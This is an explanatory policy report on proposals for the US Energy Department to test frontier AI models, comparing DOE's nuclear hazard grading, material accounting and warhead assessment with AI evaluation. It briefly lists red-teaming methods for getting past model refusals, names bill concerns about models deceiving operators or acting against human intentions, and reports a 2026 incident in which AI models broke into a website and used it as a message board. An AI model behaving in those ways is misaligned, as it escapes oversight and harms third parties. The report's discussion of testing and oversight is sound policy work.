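# Proposals for the US Department of Energy to test AI models for safety

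## Why the Energy Department is proposed as an AI tester

The US Department of Energy (DOE) maintains the country's nuclear weapons, oversees 17 research laboratories and funds a large part of American physical science. Since 2023, its own officials, members of Congress and outside policy writers have proposed that it also test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone design a nuclear weapon. Some proposals would require the largest AI companies to take part. A small office in the Commerce Department already tests such models by agreement with the companies, so the debate is about both whether testing should be compulsory and which part of the government should do it.

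### How an energy department came to run the weapons laboratories

According to E&E News, Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico began as part of the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first nuclear weapons. In 1946 Congress transferred that work from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. In 1974 it split the commission into a new regulator for commercial reactors and a research agency that kept the weapons work and the laboratories. Three years later, amid national concern about energy supply, Congress folded the research agency, including its weapons work, into a new Department of Energy. Defense is still a large part of the department's work. The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of the fiscal 2027 defense authorization bill lists about $41 billion for DOE and roughly $1.1 trillion for the Department of Defense.

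Within the department, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) maintains the country's nuclear warheads and works to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons abroad. It oversees the three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Most of the other 14 national laboratories, including Argonne and Oak Ridge, do civilian research. Contractors run nearly all 17 laboratories, which also do work for other agencies. David Turk, then deputy secretary of energy, emphasized this outside work to senators in 2023 and gave biodefense as an example, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Energy officials say their agency can lead the federal approach* (2023). After the United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, the department's weapons scientists had to assess ageing warheads largely by simulation, which is why the department acquired some of the largest computers in the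 world.

The Commerce Department's tester is much younger. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside NIST, the federal standards agency. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By November 2026 it had a third name, the title of its official NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. This report calls it CAISI, its name during most of the debate. The center signs voluntary agreements with AI companies and leads unclassified evaluations of their models. It has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since August 2024, MeriTalk reports, and later added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Congress gave it at most $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In November, ABC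 News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described it as tiny, lacking a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research.

### What testing a frontier model involves

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. An evaluation is a structured test of what such a model can do or how it behaves. Testers pick an ability that worries them, write tasks that require it, decide how to score the results, and run the model through the tasks many times, since the same prompt can produce different answers. To interpret the score, they compare it with that of a specialist or a layperson using a search engine, because a model that only repeats a public textbook adds little danger.

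Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so a low score on a test that asks plain questions may reflect refusals rather than a lack of ability. In red teaming, people or programs try to make the model do what it should not by rewording a request, hiding it in a story, splitting it into harmless-looking pieces or retraining the model on a few examples. The results are evidence about both the model's abilities and its safeguards. One success shows that the model has the ability and that someone can reach it, but a week of failed attempts shows only that this team did not get through in that time.

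AI companies do most of the safety testing on their own models. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) goes further, saying that safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations that companies produce or buy from vendors they choose. That overstates the case, because CAISI also has testing agreements with companies, though these are voluntary.

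A law that requires testing has to define which models it covers, and the usual tool is a compute threshold, a cut-off based on the number of arithmetic operations that went into training. The best-known figure is 10^26 operations, which Congress Docket gives as the line in the 2025 Senate bill described below. Engineers estimate the number with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and D is the number of tokens (the word fragments the model trains on). Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and in about four more when the training program works out how to correct it. A model with one trillion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens therefore comes to 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, just over the line. (In models that use only some of their parameters for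 each token, N counts only those in use.)

A threshold of 10^26 operations is practical because a developer can calculate a model's operation count before training starts, and an outsider can check it roughly against the hardware. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second and is busy 40% of the time would need about 2.9 million days to reach 10^26, so 29,000 such chips would need about 100 days. However, the threshold cannot measure danger. Training methods improve, so a later model can match an older one with fewer operations, and a small model can gain much of a large one's ability by training on its outputs. Bill writers have tried other cut-offs, including parameter counts and company spending, which have the same weakness.

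### From a research pitch to testing bills

The department first asked for a leading role in AI research, with testing as one part of it. In August 2023, *DOE Labs Pitching Major AI R&D Initiative to Congress* (Taylor, 2023) described laboratories laying the groundwork for a program that would build AI tools for science and security and might cost several billion dollars. At a Senate hearing that September, Turk proposed the program as Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security, and Technology (AIP, *Manchin Seeks to Expand DOE Role in AI Research*). He told senators that DOE could develop methods for "assessing and red-teaming AI models".

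Rick Stevens, a computer scientist at Argonne, made a fuller argument for testing at the same hearing. By his count, more than 1,000 large language models were in circulation in the United States and over 100 in China. "A manual process for evaluating that is not going to scale," he said, according to Nextgov/FCW. He proposed using the department's supercomputers and other AI systems to assess the models. On how to align models with human values, he said, "We don't know how to do it," and he wanted a research program to find out.

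President Biden's executive order on AI followed in October 2023. According to GovCIO's *Energy Leaders Eye Next Phase of AI*, the order told DOE to develop standards for dealing with the dangers AI could pose to critical infrastructure and cybersecurity, as well as the nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical dangers it could pose. By December the department had a new AI office, led by Helena Fu. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

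In July 2024, Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski tried to write the role into law by introducing the *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) in Congress. Its findings base the case on the department's resources: more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers at the 17 laboratories, leading supercomputers, 34 research facilities open to outside scientists, and open and classified datasets that the sponsors called a "unique asset" for developing frontier models. The only finding about assessing AI refers to Biden's order. The findings do not present the handling of nuclear material as a template for handling AI, an idea that is very important to later proposals.

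The bill's testing provision is short. The energy secretary, consulting the heads of Homeland Security, Defense, Commerce, national intelligence and the National Security Agency, would run a program to "evaluate and mitigate" the risks of AI systems. The program would begin with a list of dangerous abilities:

- generating classified information, or helping to produce nuclear weapons information
- helping to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, or threats to infrastructure
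- helping to write malware that endangers national security
- undermining public trust in AI or in national security
- deceiving a human operator, or acting autonomously against human intentions

The Senate energy committee added two weaknesses to the list: exposure to data theft and any unforeseen risk the secretary might name. The department's remit therefore went well beyond nuclear matters. The bill required the department to run a program but gave it no power over companies, so developers would not have to hand over a model or wait for a result.

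As introduced, the Senate bill authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years, $12 billion in all, for the whole AI program, with no separate sum for risk testing. The version that the committee reported on November 21, 2024 removed that figure without replacing it. A House counterpart proposed $300 million a year, and a committee approved it by voice vote in September 2024, according to FastDemocracy's *Department of Energy Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. Neither bill became law before that Congress ended in January 2025, and AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the Senate bill as defunct.

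The later bills put obligations on developers. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would have DOE test advanced models for a wide range of dangers. In July 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy introduced the *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act*, or ATOMIC Act, which would limit the testing to nuclear risks and work through NNSA.

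Neither bill has advanced. The Senate bill went to the commerce committee on the day it was introduced, and in June 2026 LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* showed no further step. The ATOMIC Act went to the House science committee, and in August AIP's *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act of 2026* listed its introduction as the only action. Both bills will lapse if they don't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

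The competing route, through CAISI, has advanced further. On June 25, 2026, the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would make CAISI permanent by law and give it $20 million a year. Roll Call reports that Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. Even $100 million is a small fraction of what the 2024 Senate bill originally proposed for DOE, although most of that money was for building AI.

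Other measures of 2026 deal with neighboring problems:

- The AI Incident Reporting Act, from late June, would make developers report safety incidents, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).
- The FRONTIER AI Act, by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, belongs to the same summer's push for regulation of advanced models.
- The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) explains.
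- Executive Order 14409 bears on how federal agencies divide the work.
- A voluntary White House framework for testing frontier models has been final since August, but the White House had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared.

None of the three bills in this list has become law. *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) reports that by early November Chamber of Progress, a technology policy coalition, was already looking to the next Congress for AI safety standards.

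### The supporters' case

The basic case for the department is that it has suitable methods, classified knowledge, secure facilities and computing power. Later sections examine each of these claims.

Supporters think much of the department's long experience with managing nuclear hazards would carry over to AI. Its staff grade nuclear facilities by the harm their contents could do, measure nuclear material to detect loss or theft, and sample stored warheads for defects. A November 2026 framework proposes a hazard scale for AI models on the same pattern. Maloy makes a looser version of the argument in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026), saying that a testing program should build on the expertise of the country's leading nuclear security experts, who already work at the laboratories. Expertise in nuclear security is different from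 a method for testing software, but the two are easily confused in this debate.

The argument from the department's classified knowledge is narrower and easier to defend. A tester has to know the right answer to grade a model's answer about nuclear weapons design. US law treats such information as Restricted Data, which is classified from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. A model could in principle generate Restricted Data without having seen a classified document, and a tester without a clearance could not reliably recognize it. CAISI's remit is to lead unclassified evaluations. The argument is weaker for subjects further from nuclear weapons, such as computer hacking, where the department has no comparable control over knowledge.

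Testing requires security because the government wants to keep its questions and answers secret and the company wants to protect its model from theft. The weapons laboratories have cleared staff, guarded buildings and classified networks. But the same Senate committee that praised the laboratories in 2024 added a section on foreign visitors to the bill. The committee found that about 40,000 foreign citizens, including more than 8,000 from China and Russia, had received access to laboratory premises, information or technology in fiscal 2023. That figure covers all 17 laboratories, including those that do open science, and does not show how many people had access to classified areas.

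DOE's Exascale Computing Project produced three machines that can each perform more than 10^18 operations a second. Testing a model takes far less computation than training it. A model with one trillion parameters would need about 2 × 10^22 operations to answer a million questions at 10,000 tokens each, one five-thousandth of the 10^26 threshold. An exascale machine at full speed could in principle finish in under six hours. Testing a thousand models of that size would take it about eight months, so Stevens's worry about scale has some merit, though most models in circulation are far smaller. For a handful of frontier models, the department's computers matter mainly if testers need to run a company's model inside a classified facility.

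## How the department grades, counts and monitors nuclear materials

Supporters hope to apply three nuclear methods to AI, which were developed separately to address different dangers. Grading facilities deals with accidents, accounting for nuclear material deals with theft, and monitoring warheads deals with aging and hidden defects. DOE publishes its rules for grading and accounting, which mostly use simple arithmetic. Much of the data on warheads is Restricted Data, so the public knows about that method largely from outside reviewers who saw the classified work and published general conclusions.

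### Hazard categories and the sum of fractions

The contractor that runs a DOE nuclear facility must show the department that the work there is safe. Under Part 830 of the nuclear rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the contractor defines the work, identifies and analyzes the hazards, puts the facility in a hazard category, writes a safety analysis and sets the controls that will protect workers and the public.

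In *Hazard Categorization of DOE Nuclear Facilities*, DOE (2018) defines the categories by how far serious harm could reach:

| Category | Possible harm | Facilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Significant beyond the site boundary | Reactors of 20 megawatts or more, and others that DOE designates |
| 2 | Significant on the site, beyond the immediate area | Smaller reactors, large stocks of radioactive material, or enough fissile material for an accidental chain reaction |
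| 3 | Significant only locally | Moderate stocks |
| Below 3 | Less than any of these | Small stocks |

For Categories 2 and 3, the department turns these descriptions into numbers by setting two thresholds for each of several hundred radioactive isotopes, measured in curies (a curie is 37 billion atomic decays a second). The Category 2 threshold is the amount that, if accidentally released, would give a person just under 300 meters away a dose of 1 rem. The Category 3 threshold is the amount that would give a person 30 meters away a dose of 10 rem. The average American receives about 0.6 rem a year from natural and medical sources.

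Cobalt-60, which hospitals and factories use as a radiation source, shows where such a threshold comes from. For Category 2, DOE assumes that an accident throws one-thousandth of a nonvolatile solid into the air. The wind dilutes the cloud, and a person at the set distance, breathing about a third of a liter of air a second, inhales roughly one thirty-millionth of what escaped. That comes to one part in 30 billion of the original stock. Inhaling a whole curie of cobalt-60 would give a dose of about 115,000 rem, so the stock that corresponds to 1 rem is

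3 × 10^10 ÷ 115,000 ≈ 260,000 curies

The department's table lists 258,000. For Category 3, the department compares five routes by which radiation could reach someone and uses the worst, which is direct radiation from the material for cobalt-60 and contaminated food for strontium-90.

Few facilities hold only one isotope. The contractor therefore divides the quantity of each isotope, Q, by its threshold, T, and adds the results:

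Q₁/T₁ + Q₂/T₂ + Q₃/T₃ + …

If the sum reaches 1, the facility belongs in the category whose thresholds the contractor used. Suppose a storage building holds 4,000 curies of tritium, 87 of cobalt-60 and 10.6 of strontium-90. With the thresholds in the current standard, the calculation looks like this:

| Isotope | Stock (curies) | Category 3 threshold | Fraction | Category 2 threshold | Fraction |
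|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tritium | 4,000 | 16,000 | 0.25 | 300,000 | 0.0133 |
| Cobalt-60 | 87 | 290 | 0.30 | 258,000 | 0.0003 |
| Strontium-90 | 10.6 | 26.5 | 0.40 | 50,700 | 0.0002 |
| Sum | | | 0.95 | | 0.014 |

The building falls just below Category 3. Another 2.65 curies of strontium-90 would raise the sum to 1.05 and move the building into Category 3, even though no single isotope would reach its own threshold. The building would still be far below Category 2. The fractions can be added only because every threshold in a column represents the same dose at the same distance. Half a threshold of one isotope therefore does about as much harm as half a threshold of another, and doses from different isotopes add together.

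In this deliberately crude first pass, the contractor must use the largest stock the building will ever hold, and does not consider whether the material is a powder or a solid block. Fissile material needs a separate check, since enough of it in one place can start a chain reaction regardless of the sum of fractions. A building that exceeds the fissile limits goes into Category 2 unless the contractor can show that the nature of the work rules out a chain reaction. The contractor cannot rely on safety equipment to show this.

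A more careful analysis can then move the category up or down. In the standard's example, the Category 3 threshold for phosphorus-32 is about 12 curies, which assumes that half of the material would become airborne. If the material is solid or dissolved in water, only 1% might become airborne, so the contractor may multiply the threshold by 50, to 600 curies, unless direct radiation then sets a lower limit. Contractors may also leave out material in sealed capsules that have passed specified tests, and may treat buildings as separate facilities if one accident could not affect both. A contractor who wants a lower category therefore has some legitimate ways to get one, but DOE must approve any downgrade to below Category 3.

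Two rules limit how optimistic the analysts can be. They must estimate the effects of each accident as if no safety controls were in place, so installing better filters cannot move a facility into a lower category. They also may not dismiss a physically possible operating accident just because they estimate its chance at less than one in a million per year.

A facility in Category 1, 2 or 3 needs a documented safety analysis. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Documented safety analysis* section requires the contractor to describe the facility and the work, to identify natural and man-made hazards systematically, and to get DOE's approval for any method the department doesn't already accept. The analysis takes more effort as the hazard grows. For many Category 3 facilities a structured list of "what if" questions is enough, while a chemical processing plant may need a study of how each component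 could fail and what would follow. According to an appendix in the Code of Federal Regulations, facilities below Category 3 are still subject to the quality assurance rules but not to the safety analysis rules.

The Category 3 thresholds are in dispute. DOE describes its 2018 thresholds as an update that uses newer dose data and keeps the same method of calculation. Staff of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body that advises the department, concluded that DOE had changed the method and had raised the Category 3 thresholds for many isotopes in a way that was not conservative. When a threshold rises, a building can drop out of Category 3 even if its contents stay the same. The staff added that the new standard may conflict with Part 830, which refers to the 1992 version. DOE (2019) lists the 2018 standard, with one set of corrections, as current.

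Experts still argue about refinements to the thresholds after more than 25 years of use, even though scientists understand the underlying science well. They can measure a stock of material in curies, they know how radiation reaches and injures people, and they can base calculations on decades of dose research and release experiments. Without that knowledge, the department could still name four categories, but it would have no principled way to set the thresholds between them.

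In a round of deregulation in May 2026, the department attached expiry dates to many of its rules but not to Part 830. DOE's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) explains that the department left it out because the nuclear safety rules underpin the federal system that covers contractors' liability for nuclear accidents.

### Material accounting

Even a facility with no safety problems can lose plutonium to a thief who has access to it. DOE's accounting rules address that danger. Their fullest recent statement is Order 474.2A, *Nuclear Material Control and Accountability* (2023), which the department replaced in August 2026.

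The order divides each site into material balance areas, which work like separate accounts in a ledger. Each area has a boundary, a custodian and fixed points where staff measure what comes in and goes out. The books run in grams for enriched uranium and most plutonium. At set intervals, the staff stop moving material, count and measure everything, and compare the result with the books. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, which oversees commercial facilities, defines the gap as the book inventory minus the physical inventory. Written out in full:

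inventory difference = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A positive difference means that the staff found less than the books led them to expect.

Take a processing area that opens the period with 500 kg of material, receives 100 kg and ships 90 kg. The books show 510 kg. The staff measure 508.5 kg, so the inventory difference is 1.5 kg. Whether that is alarming depends on how well they can measure. Suppose the typical error (the standard deviation) is 0.7 kg for each of the two stock figures and 0.1 kg for receipts and for shipments. If the errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

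√(0.7² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.7²) = 1 kg

Under the 2023 order, a facility must set a warning limit at two standard deviations and an alarm limit at three, which in this example are 2 kg and 3 kg. A difference of 1.5 kg is within both limits and needs no special inquiry. If the difference were 2.5 kg, the facility would normally have to report and investigate it, and could not usually resume work in the area until it had explained the difference.

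The inventory difference is rarely exactly zero, because every weighing and chemical analysis has some error and the errors rarely cancel. Material also sticks to the inside of pipes, filters and ventilation ducts, where staff often have to estimate it from the plant's operating data, and more leaves in waste that is hard to measure. In *Plutonium: The First 50 Years* (1996), DOE reported a cumulative inventory difference of 2.8 metric tons for the whole American plutonium program, out of roughly 111 tons that it had made or acquired. It attributed the gap largely to measurement error, early estimates and material left in equipment. That explanation is probably right, but the accounting records alone cannot prove it, because stolen material would leave the same kind of gap.

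If measurement errors are normally distributed, about one stocktake in 20 will exceed the two-deviation limit even when nothing has been stolen. An area that takes stock every two months therefore has roughly one chance in four of at least one false warning a year. Wider limits would produce fewer false warnings but miss more thefts.

A patient thief can also stay under the limit. Someone who removes half a kilogram from the example area in each period will probably never set off an alarm in any one of them. To catch this, the order requires facilities to add up the differences over many periods and test them for trends. The sum is more informative than it looks, because one period's closing stock is the next period's opening stock, and the errors in all the stocktakes in between cancel out. After six periods the thief has taken 3 kg, while the error in the total has hardly grown:

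√(0.7² + 0.7² + 6 × (0.1² + 0.1²)) ≈ 1.05 kg

The running total would then be, on average, almost three standard deviations, well over the warning limit and just below the alarm limit. A faulty scale can produce the same pattern. If the scale at the receiving dock reads half a percent high, each 100 kg delivery will create an apparent shortage of half a kilogram.

Much of the order therefore concerns the instruments and the people who use them. Staff must check scales each day they use them, against standards traceable to national references. If one check reading falls outside three standard deviations, or two out of three readings fall outside two standard deviations, staff must not use the instrument until it performs properly again. When material moves between sites, the shipper measures it and the receiver often must too, and the two sites must examine the differences between their measurements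 over time. People taking inventory normally work in pairs. At sites with the most sensitive material, the accounting office must not report to the managers who run operations, and nobody may be the only auditor of their own records.

Some facilities hold thousands of sealed containers and cannot inspect them all at every stocktake. They can draw a random sample, provided that it would detect a given rate of faults with 95% confidence. For the most sensitive material the rate is 3%, for the next category 5%, and for the rest 10%. In a large store, the number of containers to inspect follows from

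n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − fault rate)

which gives 99, 59 and 29 containers. The order combines sampling with tamper-indicating seals, searches at exits and a rule that two people must be present when anyone opens the most sensitive stores. Accounting detects a loss after it has happened, and only if it is large enough, so the department does not rely on it alone.

How strictly a site must count nuclear material depends on what a thief could do with it. The order's grading table sorts material into four categories by amount and form. Two kilograms of plutonium metal is in the top category, but plutonium oxide reaches it only at 6 kg, because a thief would have more work to do. For the top two categories, sites must take stock of processing areas every two months and storage areas every six months, though sites that monitor their containers continuously can do so less often. Material in the lowest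 category must be counted only every two years.

The method is less able to detect a weapon's worth of missing material at larger plants. A plant ten times as large as the example, with the same percentage errors, would have a standard deviation of 10 kg and a warning limit of 20 kg, but the amount needed for a weapon would stay the same. Better instruments, more frequent stocktakes and smaller accounting areas help but cost money.

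Sanborn's *Guidance document on the variance propagation requirements in DOE Order 5633.3*, written for an earlier version of the rules, advises sites to start with a simple statistical description of their errors, compare it with past inventory differences and improve it as data accumulate. A new plant has no past inventory differences to compare, so its limits are partly guesswork at first.

On August 5, 2026, the department replaced this order and seven other security orders with a single shorter one, *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026). The new order keeps the grading table, the material balance areas and the requirement that measurements be good enough to detect theft. It drops the department-wide stocktaking schedule and the limits of two and three standard deviations, and lets the federal official responsible for each site approve how often the site takes stock. According to Berkeley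 Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026), the change was part of a larger overhaul that revised or cancelled about 58 directives and aimed to improve efficiency without weakening safety or security.

The old numbers still apply at some sites, because existing contract terms bind until changed. Some laboratories changed theirs quickly; Fermilab records that the new order replaced the old one in its contract on August 18. A site may still choose strict limits under the new order, but anyone who cites DOE's accounting as a model of uniform, numerical rules is now describing a cancelled order and the practice of individual sites.

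### Judging warheads without explosive tests

The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests, including 24 joint tests with Britain, before it stopped in 1992. The warheads stayed in service as their plastics, explosives and metals aged, and since the mid-1990s the laboratories have had to judge every year whether they would still work.

The evidence starts with stockpile surveillance, in which the department withdraws a sample of warheads of each type every year. Technicians take them apart, mainly at the Pantex plant in Texas. They look for corrosion, cracks and chemical changes, and test the electronics and other non-nuclear parts. Some of the sampled weapons fly on military missiles or aircraft after technicians replace their nuclear parts with instruments. Technicians also cut open a few of the plutonium cores, called pits.

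For decades the usual sample was 11 warheads of each type a year. The reasoning resembles that for sealed containers. If 10% of the warheads of a type share a defect, the chance that a random sample of 22, two years' worth, includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.9^22 ≈ 0.90

If only 1% have the defect, the chance of finding it falls to about 20%. This surveillance is good at finding widespread faults, such as a material that ages badly, but poor at finding rare ones. It also finds only what the inspectors know how to look for. The department's inspector general reported backlogs of surveillance tests in 2001 and 2006, and in 2009 JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the government, warned that the surveillance program was becoming inadequate.

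A defect in a part matters only if it affects how the weapon performs, and scientists use computer simulations to estimate that effect. They check their codes by simulating old nuclear tests and comparing the results with the recorded measurements. Newer experiments test parts of the physics. Lasers at Livermore produce extreme temperatures and pressures, X-ray machines at Los Alamos photograph mock implosions, and small underground experiments in Nevada use plutonium without reaching a self-sustaining chain reaction. None of these experiments reproduces a whole weapon. The codes have also contained settings that scientists adjusted to match past tests, so agreement with those tests is weaker evidence of the codes' accuracy than it seems.

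Research on how plutonium ages has raised estimates of how long pits last. Early planning figures put the life of a pit at 45 to 60 years. The laboratories then studied old pits, as well as plutonium they had made to age faster by adding an isotope that decays more quickly. JASON reviewed the work in 2006 and concluded that, considering plutonium ageing alone, most types of pit would last at least 100 years. In 2019 the group criticized the department for not having given such studies enough priority since the 2006 review.

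All this feeds into a yearly assessment, which President Clinton began in 1995 and Congress wrote into law in 2002. The directors of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia each report on the safety, reliability and performance of the weapons their laboratory is responsible for, and state whether they need an explosive test to resolve any problem. The head of US Strategic Command, which would use the weapons, makes a separate assessment. The secretaries of energy and defense send the reports to the president with their own conclusions, and the president forwards them to Congress. People often call the assessment annual certification, its original name, but the laboratories now mostly use "certification" for new or modified warheads.

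### Margin, uncertainty and rival reviews

In the early 2000s the two laboratories that design nuclear explosives, Los Alamos and Livermore, adopted a common way to express their confidence that a warhead will work. Bruce Goodwin of Livermore and Raymond Juzaitis of Los Alamos set it out in a 2003 paper, *National Certification Methodology for the Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. A warhead works in stages, and each must perform well enough to set off the next. For each critical point, scientists estimate the margin, M, by which the expected performance exceeds the minimum that the next stage needs. They also estimate the uncertainty, U, in both the expected performance and the minimum. If M/U is comfortably greater than 1, the weapon should work even if their estimates are off.

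Suppose, in arbitrary units, that a stage needs at least 60, give or take 3, and that the simulations predict 80, give or take 6. The margin is 20. If the scientists add the two uncertainties, U is 9 and the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 2.2. If they treat the errors as independent and combine them as in material accounting, U is about 6.7 and the ratio is 3.0, even though the weapon and the evidence are the same.

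Managers can use the ratio to identify which points in a weapon are closest to failing. They can then raise the margin, for instance by replacing an ageing part more often, or reduce the uncertainty through research. But the ratio is not a probability of success, and readers cannot convert it into one without knowing what the scientists meant by U. If U is one standard deviation of a normal distribution, a ratio of 2 leaves about a 2% chance of failure, but if U is a limit that the error can never exceed, even a ratio just above 1 leaves no chance of failure.

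In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that Los Alamos and Livermore did not fully agree on how to define and calculate the quantities in the method. In 2009 a National Academies committee published a fuller review, *Evaluation of Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties Methodology for Assessing and Certifying the Reliability of the Nuclear Stockpile*. The committee judged the framework sound and valuable but found serious problems in how the laboratories estimated uncertainty. The codes represented some physical processes crudely or not at all, computers were not powerful enough to show that every calculation had settled on a stable answer, and too few experiments tested the codes' predictions. Scientists might also have missed some sources of error.

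The last of these is the hardest to fix. Suppose the example above also has a source of error of size 18 that nobody has thought of. The true ratio would be about 0.7 if the scientists add the uncertainties and just over 1.0 if they combine them as independent errors, but they would still report 2.2 or 3.0. Handling the known errors more carefully would not reveal the mistake. Expert judgment fills part of the gap, since someone has to decide which processes to include and how far to trust a code outside the range of past tests. The experts may be right, but the final number does not show how much it depends on their judgment.

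Rivalry between the laboratories is the main protection against a shared blind spot. Los Alamos is responsible for the W76 warhead on submarine missiles, for example, and Livermore for the W87 on land-based missiles. Each laboratory also assesses the other's weapons, using its own scientists and codes. These reviewers know the subject as well as the designers do, have access to the secret data, and would be glad to find a mistake. Federal law also requires each laboratory director to appoint a red team of experts to challenge the laboratory's conclusions before they go to the secretaries.

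The two laboratories draw on the same archive of tests, share some physics data and answer to the same agency, so they could agree and both be wrong. *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), by another National Academies committee, found that reviews between the laboratories were healthy but that real competition in weapon design had faded since the Cold War. It recommended new competitions that would go as far as building prototypes without nuclear material, partly to maintain designers' skills.

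Even the best reviewers need something to compare a prediction with. For warheads, they have measured yields, a detailed physical account of how the weapon works and how it could fail, and the records of 1,054 explosions. No new tests are adding to those records. As warheads age and their parts are replaced, they gradually differ more from the ones that designers tested, and the assessments depend more on the codes and on the judgment of people who have never seen a test.

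## Which nuclear methods carry over to AI models

Supporters of giving the Energy Department a larger role in AI disagree about how much AI has in common with nuclear technology. In 2024 Daniel Poneman, a former deputy secretary of energy, conceded in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa* that the analogy with atomic fission "breaks down rather quickly". He noted that private companies lead the work on AI, so no government can monopolize it.

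Poneman argued for using the department's institutions rather than copying the Manhattan Project. The department and its predecessors have protected nuclear secrets for almost 80 years. Idaho National Laboratory helps rival companies design new reactors, and uses confidentiality agreements and separate teams of scientists to keep each company's secrets from the others. An AI tester that held unreleased models from competing companies would need similar arrangements. Poneman also wanted Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law early, modeled on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, because adding security to a finished technology is costly, as it was with the internet.

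The government had more leverage over nuclear companies than it has over AI companies. When Congress passed the 1954 act, the government owned all the fissile material in the country, and it kept that monopoly for another ten years. Anyone who wanted reactor fuel had to accept its terms. AI companies now have bigger computers than the department's laboratories and do not depend on the department for anything comparable to fuel. Poneman's argument supports using the department as a discreet host for companies that want testing, but it doesn't show how to measure a model's danger.

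The November 2026 paper *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, which names no author, proposes that NIST, the national laboratories and the defense, intelligence and health agencies jointly set AI hazard levels, with required safeguards for each. The levels would be modeled on DOE's hazard categories and on the biosafety levels that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sets for laboratories. They would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, and the agencies would have six months to publish the levels. Federal examiners would work inside the leading AI companies. Suppliers of AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions would have to disclose known risks and could be liable for harm if they knowingly concealed serious risks or recklessly ignored warning signs.

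### Examiners and liability

The plan for examiners carries over easily because it depends on access and skilled people rather than on the physical properties of nuclear material. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant, and DOE posts representatives at its nuclear facilities. The framework would give AI examiners full access to models and facilities while developers are still building the safeguards. A report commissioned by California's governor also proposed independent monitors inside AI laboratories, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

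In May 2026, OpenAI's models broke into a German website and used it as a message board. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) cites Reuters reporting that company officials learned of the incident weeks before the public did and kept it quiet. An examiner with access to internal records could have told the government sooner.

Even inspectors stationed at a plant can miss problems. Resident inspectors were working at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio while acid ate through the lid of the reactor vessel. In 2002 workers found that only a steel lining less than a centimeter thick held back the pressurized water where the acid had eaten through. Examiners at an AI company would need to know what to look for and have the power to stop work when they found it.

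The liability proposal comes from weapons procurement. Under a 1988 Supreme Court decision, *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a military supplier can escape liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier disclosed the dangers it knew about. This defense can still protect a supplier that should have known about a danger but did not. The framework is meant to close that gap. Nuclear law is of little help here, because the department covers its nuclear contractors' liability to the public for accidents, even when a contractor is at fault. The department can fine contractors for breaking safety rules, but the framework would put much more of the cost of harm on the company.

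### Hazard levels without a common unit

The essay *Safety standards* says that a safety standard needs a trigger that indicates how dangerous a system is and a set of obligations that follow. The obligations are easier to devise. The essay's list of them, which includes minimum spending on security tests and limits on the number of users, took a few hours to come up with.

The trigger works for nuclear facilities because radiation dose gives the thresholds a common unit, which AI lacks. Test scores come closer to measuring danger than training compute does, but they cannot be added together the way fractions of a radiation threshold can.

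Suppose an attack has three independent steps, and a novice has a 20% chance of completing each. The chance of completing all three is 0.2³, or 0.8%. A model that doubles the novice's chance at every step raises that chance eightfold, to 0.4³, or 6.4%. But if the novice can't complete the third step even with the model's help, doubling the chance at the other two adds no danger. A hazard score for AI would have to reflect how abilities combine, which differs between kinds of attack.

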